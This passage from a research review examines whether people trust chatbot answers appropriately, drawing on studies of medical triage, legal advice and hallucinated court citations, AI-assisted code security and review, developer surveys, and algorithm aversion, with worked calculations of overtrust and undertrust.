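The audits found undertriage rates of 52% for ChatGPT Health and 8% to 22% for the three chatbots in the respiratory audit. These rates differ too much to give a single error rate for chatbots on emergencies. The audits tested different products, and the ChatGPT Health test included emergencies that don't look like emergencies. The respiratory audit also had only 50 high-risk responses per model, so its 8% rate represents four responses.

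The mix of cases in a test also affects the models' scores. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right urgency 89.11% of the time. But 25 of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% without any medical knowledge. The models did well on the emergencies, and more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that needed none.

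Chatbots seem to be weaker on mental health. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the urgency was right or acceptable in 80.0% of ChatGPT's responses, 72.2% of Gemini's and 61.1% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. In 30 cases of someone in crisis, ChatGPT included all the elements doctors expect in a response 12 times, Gemini 8 times and Doubao 4 times.

Chatbot answers are safer when patients use them to learn about a diagnosis they already have. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* compared 100 answers from five chatbots, including GPT-5.5, with medical guidelines and found no harmful advice and no direct contradictions. Kimi and Gemini left out more of the key information than the others. Patients are unlikely to notice such omissions because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

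These audits used written cases and questions, so they most resemble Bean and colleagues' tests of the models alone. In those tests, the models' accuracy at naming conditions was nearly three times that of the people who used them. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions and so lose less accuracy when people use them, but audits that supply all the symptoms can't measure that.

If ChatGPT Health tells a person with ketoacidosis to see a doctor within a day or two, the person has little reason to doubt the advice. Most people would expect a careful adviser to respond this way, treating the symptoms as serious and recommending a doctor. Only someone who already knew how fast ketoacidosis can kill would recognise the delay as a dangerous mistake.

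## How well do people judge legal answers from a chatbot?

No strong study seems to have asked lay people how likely a chatbot's legal answer is to be right and compared their estimates with a lawyer's verdict on the same answer. Shekar and colleagues could compare readers' verdicts on medical answers with accuracy because doctors had graded the answers first. In law, researchers have measured how willing people are to act on a chatbot's advice, and lawyers have checked other legal answers for errors.

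### Would people act on a chatbot's legal advice?

The closest experiments are in *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum. In one, a tenant asked whether a landlord who had allowed a dog could now evict her for keeping one. For each, the researchers collected a short piece of advice from GPT-4o and another from a lawyer who specialised in the subject.

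Participants were lay people living in the United Kingdom. Each read advice on all 18 questions, half from GPT-4o and half from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they "would feel confident acting on the advice provided".

| | Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
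| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on the lawyers', and the second experiment confirmed this with new participants. Among people who knew the source, the difference was too small to be reliable. Telling people the source seems mainly to have raised their ratings of the lawyers' advice. The researchers suggest this may be because people felt they ought to trust a lawyer. But the evidence that knowing the source changed people's preference is weak, with a p-value of 0.04 and a Bayesian test that barely favoured an effect.

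Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted longer explanations more, but length can't explain the preference for GPT-4o here, because its advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. GPT-4o's text was harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues think people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers were also at a disadvantage because they rarely reduce their advice to one paragraph.

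The researchers discuss these results as a risk of overtrust, but they didn't check whether any of the advice was correct. If GPT-4o's advice was as good as the lawyers', preferring it did no harm.

### Recognising the author is not recognising a correct answer

In a third experiment, 110 people rated each piece of advice from 1 (definitely written by a language model) to 6 (definitely written by a lawyer). Their AUC was 0.59, so they could tell the two apart slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues' readers had almost the same AUC for a different skill, telling right trivia answers from wrong ones.

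Knowing whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote legal advice helps a reader judge whether it is correct only to the extent that one is more accurate than the other. Schneiders and colleagues didn't measure that difference. Suppose a reader always knows who wrote the advice and trusts only the lawyers. If the lawyers and the chatbot each get six of nine questions right, her trust predicts correctness with an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. If the lawyers get eight right and the chatbot five, her AUC rises to 0.71.

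In some cases, the lawyer and GPT-4o disagreed about the law. One person wanted a coloured metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material matter only in special cases, such as a listed building or a conservation area. If the lawyer is right and no special case applies, someone who follows GPT-4o's advice gives up the fence they wanted unnecessarily. Even a reader who suspected that a chatbot wrote GPT-4o's answer would need to know planning law to tell which answer was right.

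Another question misnamed the law under which someone's father had received a ticket. The lawyer identified the probable act and explained that the ticket was for breaking a traffic order on that road. GPT-4o accepted the wrong name and explained the offence of obstructing the road instead.

Schneiders and colleagues have published all the advice and every rating, so researchers could extend the study without recruiting new participants. Lawyers who don't know the source could grade the 36 pieces of advice, and comparing their grades with the ratings would show how well people's willingness to act separated good advice from bad. This wouldn't measure calibration, because a rating of 7 out of 9 isn't a probability.

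### What lawyers find in chatbots' advice

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, using questions based on 65 American court cases about people who gave legal advice without a licence. Each conversation had three messages. In 58.4% of the responses, the model gave advice that courts reserve for lawyers, such as which document to file in a foreclosure case. This figure doesn't measure how often the advice was wrong.

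Four attorneys reviewed ten conversations each, on immigration, foreclosure or personal injury, and found much of the advice incomplete, misleading or dangerous. Some chatbots left out forms needed for a complete immigration application, so the authorities might have rejected it. Llama 4 Scout recommended threatening to file a complaint with the state's insurance department, which one attorney said might count as extortion.

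Clients would have trouble noticing many of these faults. For example, the chatbots didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, and a client who doesn't know that the question matters won't notice that it's missing. According to one of the attorneys, clients tend to focus on broken bones, so a lawyer has to ask about other injuries.

Forty conversations are too few to estimate an error rate. The attorneys also knew they were reading chatbots' answers and saw the researchers' judgments on whether each response broke the rules. Either could have made the attorneys harsher, much as knowing the source seems to have affected the doctors who graded medical answers for Shekar and colleagues.

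A chatbot can warn users of its limits by telling them to consult a lawyer. Across all models, 81.0% of responses recommended a lawyer or another source of legal help, but only 38.8% of responses from OpenAI's chat-latest model did. The rate fell between the first and second messages for 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points. Escher and colleagues say that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The evidence that newer models give more legal advice is much stronger.

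People without legal training have few other ways to check a chatbot's legal answers. Escher and colleagues cite earlier research on Reddit users, which found that people often don't verify these answers with an outside source, or verify them by asking another chatbot.

### Research tools that vendors sold as reliable

Lawyers can buy tools that search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the documents it retrieves. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools against their vendors' claims. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that this method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

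The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools failed. They asked the tools these questions between March and May 2024 and graded each answer by hand as accurate, incomplete or a hallucination. Accurate answers were true and cited sources that supported them. Incomplete answers were refusals or true answers without a source. Hallucinations contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer.

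| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but a lawyer has more reason to trust an answer from Lexis+ AI. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI was wrong about 21% of the time, Westlaw's tool 44% and Ask Practical Law AI 46%.

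Part of the dispute with the vendors is about the meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis said in 2024 that it promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that its answers were perfect. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was real, as LexisNexis had promised, but the answer was false, so a lawyer who took "hallucination-free" to mean accurate would have trusted the tool too much.

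Some errors were harder to spot than an invented case. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, as support for the opposite of what the court decided. As with search answers, a working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim, and a lawyer would have to read the decision to find out.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, including some about overturned decisions and some with false premises, so these percentages aren't error rates for everyday legal research. They also counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement, which put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers were the longest. They did not ask lawyers how much they trusted the answers.

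LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test, so the results may not apply to the products lawyers use now. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still gives 17% to 33% as the error rate for such tools. It also cites a 2026 appeals court case, *United States v. Farris*, as an example. The case is evidence that these errors persist, but not that they are still as common.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

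Court records show that trained lawyers also act on wrong answers. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected similar decisions from around the world in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database had 129 cases when The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported on it in 2025. Escher and colleagues report that it had 2,199 by 16 October 2026.

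Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The database is therefore also evidence of overreliance among people without legal training, who may be unable to check a citation or afford a lawyer.

Lawyers can check citations, so their mistakes are clearer failures of judgement. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude. His clerk found invented quotations in the first draft, so he asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. According to the court, he had believed the output was accurate. He was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course.

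The Louisiana order is unusually good evidence because it records what the lawyer believed, while most filings show only that someone acted on a chatbot's answer. A lawyer with a deadline in an hour might file a brief despite doubting it, and Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure contributes to these errors.

Lawyers at large firms make such mistakes too. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors, some of which it called clerical, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

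Legal expertise helps less than one might expect in recognising an invented case. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report published by The Straits Times, that citations always follow the same format, which makes them easy for a model to imitate, and that no lawyer knows every past case. An invented case can also fit the argument perfectly, whereas a doctor may notice that a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms. A lawyer has to look the case up, which is usually quick.

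### Why the court cases can't give an error rate

Researchers can't calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material because nobody records how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Charlotin states that his database doesn't track all use of AI in court filings. 2,199 filings with invented material would be about 2% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but only about 0.02% of ten million.

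The number of bad filings is also uncertain. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that judges and opponents probably miss many invented citations, that judges don't mention all those they find, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Counts also depend on the rules for including a case. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by including suspected ones, while Charlotin's database had 59 when AFP reported on it earlier that year.

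Calculating an overreliance rate for lawyers would also require knowing how many wrong answers they received, including those they caught. Charlotin's database can't include an invented case that a lawyer deleted before filing. The same thousands of court decisions could therefore result from lawyers catching 99 out of every 100 invented cases or only one in ten.

The 17-fold growth since 2025 doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful, because more people may be using AI, judges may be checking more citations, and more readers may be sending cases to Charlotin, who relies partly on their reports. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the students who work at law firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

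The records are probably also a skewed sample of the errors lawyers miss. Charlotin's database held roughly 1,800 cases when Blaze News reported on it. About 1,500 involved invented case law and about 750 involved misrepresented case law, and some involved both. An opposing lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but has to read a real decision to discover that a brief misstates it. Misstatements of real cases, which Magesh and colleagues found in the commercial tools, are therefore more likely to escape notice in court.

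## Do programmers trust generated code as much as it deserves?

Programmers can check a chatbot's work by running it, which patients and litigants can't do. If generated code calls a library that isn't installed, it stops with an error message. If it adds up a column wrongly, it fails a test that compares its total with the known one. But code can also give the right result on every input the programmer tries and the wrong result on others, or work as intended and still have a security flaw.

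### Which errors show up when the code runs

Suppose a generated function gives the wrong output on a fraction $q$ of possible inputs, and a programmer tries $n$ inputs picked at random. The chance that she sees no error is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a programmer tests generated code on 20 random inputs, she has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault that affects half of all inputs, but a 98% chance of missing one that affects one input in a thousand. She can also test unusual inputs, but only the ones she thinks of. Security flaws are even harder to find this way, because ordinary use may never trigger them, while an attacker looks for inputs that do.

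Testing also changes how much trust the code deserves. Suppose a model writes 100 functions, 60 of them correct, and running them exposes 30 of the 40 wrong ones. If the programmer discards those, 60 of the 70 left are correct, or 86%. She should be 60% confident in a function before testing and 86% confident in one she keeps afterward. If a survey asks whether she trusts AI code, she could be answering about the code before or after testing.

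### Less secure code that its authors thought more secure

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared how secure people's code was with how secure they thought it was. The 47 participants, two thirds of them undergraduates, had up to two hours to complete a set of short programming tasks. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 33 could use Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code that predates ChatGPT, and 14 had no AI. Everyone could search the web. Two raters judged each solution.

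| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a secret key | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in C | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, Codex often wrote code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../passwords" passes this check but leads outside the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A programmer who tests the function only on ordinary files will see it work and miss the error.

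In the signing task, one participant received code with a line missing. The error message showed what was wrong, so the participant added the line, wrote tests, saw the code pass and submitted it, but the code was still insecure.

After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their solution was. People with AI gave higher average ratings than people without it on all five tasks, but wrote less secure code on four of them. Among people whose solutions to the encryption task were insecure, the average rating was 3.5 for those with AI and 2.0 for those without it.

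The evidence for the drop in security is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The group without AI had 14 people, so one person shifts a percentage by seven points. When Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks, people with AI had about half the odds of writing secure code, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. On the database task, 36% of people with AI wrote code open to attack. The figure for people without AI is 7% in the paper's text but 21% in its table. If the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

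People who wrote secure code with AI trusted the assistant, Codex, less than the rest did. Only one of the 33 people using it solved the signing task securely, and that person rated their trust at 1.0, against an average of 3.53 for the others. On the folder task, the four who wrote secure code gave an average rating of 1.5, against 4.0 for the others. Distrust may have led those four to check more carefully, or they may have known enough about security both to distrust Codex and to write secure code without it.

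Other researchers found a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than people without them. Perry and colleagues' own C task also gave mixed results.

### Errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions

Programmers also ask chatbots for explanations, which they can't check by running them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with ones people had written. The programmers overlooked the incorrect information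 39% of the time, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, partly because it was thorough and well written.

These programmers caught most of the errors, while Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers to science problems. But twelve people are too few to establish how much expertise helps, and the two tasks differed. Partly wrong answers also counted as incorrect, so a programmer who missed an error may still have got code that worked.

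### Feeling faster while working more slowly

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested a different belief, about how much time AI saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues report the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

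Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%.

The developers badly misjudged how much the tools helped them, but this doesn't show that they trusted the code too much. A developer could judge every suggestion correctly and still forget how long she had spent writing prompts, waiting and reading. Another could stop looking for bugs and be right that she was working faster.

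The belief would have been about right for other developers. Libnanews' *Developers* describes trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which those who used GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. If they worked the same hours, they spent about 21% less time on each task. People may therefore be poor judges of whether they are among those who benefit, much as they struggle to predict which questions a model will get right.

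METR published a follow-up in February 2026 that included newly recruited developers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, METR warned of selection effects and called its evidence "very weak". Random assignment works only if developers are willing to do the tasks without AI. If those who gain most from AI decline to take part, or withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand, the trial misses the largest gains. The 2025 trial therefore remains METR's clearest comparison of perceived and measured speed, though it used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

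### What developers say in surveys

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) found that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and 3% trusted it highly. The survey drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Many developers complained of output that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes their time.

Use of AI tools rose over the same period, from 44% of developers in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). But the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025. Among people learning to code, the share with moderate or high trust in the accuracy of AI output fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the survey, because Stack Overflow added a neutral option in 2025 that drew some people who would otherwise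 have picked a side.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which ran from 23 June to 5 August, replaced the question about accuracy with one about how much people trust AI output as part of their workflow.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
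| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports a huge increase in the share of developers with some trust in AI output, from 31% in 2025 to 87%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 87% combines the four answers that contain "I trust it", so it includes developers who trust only what they can verify. In 2025, those developers could reasonably have said that they distrusted the accuracy of AI. The new question is more useful for showing that trust can depend on checking, since nearly half of the respondents chose the answer that says theirs does.

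The 2026 figure for use isn't quite comparable with earlier years either. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% use no AI tools, so about 83% do. But Our World in Data notes that the question now covers AI agents as well as tools, and asks about people's role at work rather than their development process.

The respondents are volunteers who mostly come across the survey through Stack Overflow, and that group may be changing. The number of responses fell from 49,009 to 30,903 in a year, and in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who have replaced the site with a chatbot are less likely to see the survey, so the respondents could be more sceptical of generated code than developers in general.

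### What happens to generated code at work

Company records show how closely people check code before they accept it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared version. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and Claude Code was the main tool.

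| Share of pull requests | Before the change | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Lack of time explains much of the drop in human review, which could be mistaken for growing trust. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers seem to have cut back on reviewing all code, without being more lenient towards AI code.

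The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues call the rate essentially flat. Reviewers may have become stricter, or authors may have abandoned more attempts because each one took less effort.

The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, meaning that they undid the change, fell slightly. It is tempting to conclude that the code deserved the lighter review. But a developer reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it:

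$$\text{revert rate} = d \times s \times u$$

Here $d$ is the share of merged changes with a fault, $s$ is the share of those faults that somebody notices, and $u$ is the share of noticed faults that developers fix by reverting the change. If 10% of changes are faulty, people notice 40% of the faults, and developers fix half of those by reverting the change, the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% and the share of faults noticed halves to 20%, the revert rate is still 2%.

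A steady revert rate is good evidence against a surge of changes that immediately break the product, because people notice such breakages quickly and undoing the change is usually the fastest fix. It is weak evidence about security flaws, rare cases and code that will be hard to maintain, because those problems may go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they can't rule out harm to quality.

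Their other results are mixed. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature, although a colleague might have made the fix instead. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, adoption was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be for new faults in generated code or for old ones that developers finally had time to repair.

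Data from other companies look worse. *Vibe Coding* cites figures on 22,000 developers up to May 2026 from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than the developers' output. More code could explain the rise in bugs per developer, but not the rise in incidents per pull request.

In open-source projects, people seem to choose which generated changes to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of the tests that agents wrote, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human authors varied only from 8% to 14%. Reviewing riskier changes more often is sensible if people judge the risk correctly. Skipping review of tests is questionable,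 however, because a faulty test can hide an error that running the code would otherwise have exposed.

Studies disagree on whether AI code gets less review overall. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people across 224 organisations reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

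### Does it make sense to use code one distrusts?

Falling trust amid rising use would be a contradiction if people needed to trust code in order to use it. They don't, as long as they can check it. Let $p$ be the chance that the generated code is right, $W$ the time a developer would need to write it herself, and $C$ the time she needs to request and check it. If her check catches every error, and she writes the code herself when it fails, using AI saves time when

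$$p \times W > C$$

If writing the code takes an hour and requesting and checking it takes ten minutes, AI is worth trying whenever it is right more than one time in six. A developer who expects most of the output to be wrong could still sensibly use it every day. METR's trial suggests that developers can underestimate $C$, the time spent requesting and checking code, but they could make that mistake however much they trusted the code.

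IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* covers a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 or more years.

The fall in trust isn't clearly a correction either. It would be one if developers had overtrusted AI code in 2024 and their beliefs had since moved closer to its accuracy. But Stack Overflow's trust figures, like those from the news surveys, can't be compared with an error rate. The models also improved between the two surveys. If developers' expectations fell while accuracy rose, some may have gone from trusting the code about the right amount to trusting it too little.

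@IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. Only 4% fully trusted AI code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. These answers can be consistent. Someone who expects 95% of the code to be right doesn't fully trust it, and can reasonably skip the check on a script she will run once and delete. It would be inconsistent to distrust code and use it unchecked for something important. The survey figures don't show how many of the skipped checks were on throwaway scripts and how many were on code that handles payments or passwords, so they don't establish whether developers' distrust leads them to check the code that matters.

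## Is trust too high or too low overall?

Many developers say they distrust AI code, but people who read doubtful medical answers from GPT-3 called 87% of them valid. Before ChatGPT, psychologists studying how people take advice from statistical models also disagreed, with some concluding that people avoid algorithms and others that people prefer them to human advisers.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

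*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people used details from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done in the programme. Some first had a practice round of 15 applicants, where they saw how accurate their own forecasts, the model's or both were. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

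The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. But participants who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the figure of 163 pounds, and guessed again. They read that the figure came either from an algorithm or from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

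$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

On average, people gave a weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people. This preference was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

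These results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. People seem to start out well disposed towards algorithms and then react badly to their errors.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's without trusting it too much. In one experiment, participants guessed the weight of a man who weighed 164 pounds, then saw the average of 415 people's guesses, described as coming from either an algorithm or other people. A participant who first guessed 143 would typically have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Both groups relied too little on excellent advice, but the group that showed "algorithm appreciation" came closer to the right amount.

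Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have since compared people's responses to AI and to humans. They report the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a negative number means that people favoured humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies. People favoured AI (0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach, as in forecasting sales. Otherwise they favoured humans (−0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives diagnosing skin cancer as an example of a task where people favour humans, although AI can match human performance.

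Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average of −0.21 across 440 results, but the average was close to zero in the most recent years. Even an average of zero wouldn't show that people trust AI the right amount, because people who rate an excellent system and a mediocre human equally are undertrusting the system.

### Do these findings apply to chatbots?

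Participants in the 2015 studies had to choose one forecaster to determine every result. Chatbot users rarely face such a choice, because they can accept one answer, edit the next and ignore a third. That freedom probably makes them more willing to use a chatbot. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

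A chatbot also gives reasons, while the older systems usually gave a number. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people were much more likely to adopt a language model's answer after a conversation than after a hint that only named the answer. People also adopted language models' answers more often than those of human advisers (83% against 65%).

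Following these advisers more often looks like appreciation, but they argued for assigned answers, some of them false. Whether following them was a good idea depends on how often they were right.

### The same behaviour at two levels of accuracy

In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Write $a$ for the model's accuracy, $w$ for the share of wrong answers that people adopt, and $r$ for the share of right answers that they reject. Then, out of all the answers people see,

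$$\text{wrong answers adopted} = (1-a)\,w \qquad \text{right answers rejected} = a\,r$$

If people adopt 79.8% of a model's wrong answers ($w$) and reject 7.3% of its right ones ($r$), a model that is right half the time will have them adopting a wrong answer in about 40% of cases and rejecting a right one in about 4%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the figures are about 4% and 7%. An observer would conclude that people trust the less accurate model far too much and the more accurate one slightly too little, although $w$ and $r$ are the same for both.

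Other experiments give different rates, so the table repeats the calculation for three more. The last row is from Palod and colleagues' experiment, which showed people answers to science problems. That row counts an answer as adopted if people judged it correct.

| | Wrong answers adopted ($w$) | Right answers rejected ($r$) | Adopted wrong / rejected right, model 50% accurate | Adopted wrong / rejected right, model 95% accurate | Accuracy at which the two are equal |
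|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, experiment 1 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 40% / 4% | 4% / 7% | 92% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% | 37% / 10% | 4% / 19% | 79% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% | 29% / 4% | 3% / 7% | 88% |
| Science problems, answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% | 27% / 20% | 3% / 38% | 58% |

With every set of rates, readers adopt the weaker model's wrong answers more often than they reject its right ones, and the reverse holds for the stronger model. The accuracy at which the two mistakes are equally common varies from 58% to 92%, so no single threshold applies to all readers and questions.

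For example, the dermatologists who used Llama 4 Scout accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice at about the same rate. Because the model was usually right, most of their mistakes were rejections of right advice.

These figures cover only the answers people asked for. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people didn't open the chat on about 46% of the questions. In the later experiments, people who hardly used the chat scored about the same as people without AI. If the same was true in the first experiment, people would get about 21 of every 46 questions right when they didn't open the chat, while a chatbot that is 95% accurate would get about 44. People could therefore lose more correct answers by not consulting a good model than by doubting its answers. But they would probably consult a chatbot more if they knew it was that accurate.

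### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

Researchers can make trust look too high or too low by choosing which questions to show. For example, if a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and an experimenter studying errors uses all 50 it got wrong and a random 50 it got right, the model's accuracy is 95% on the full set but 50% in the experiment.

| | Answers shown | Wrong answers adopted | Right answers rejected |
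|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 40 | 69 |

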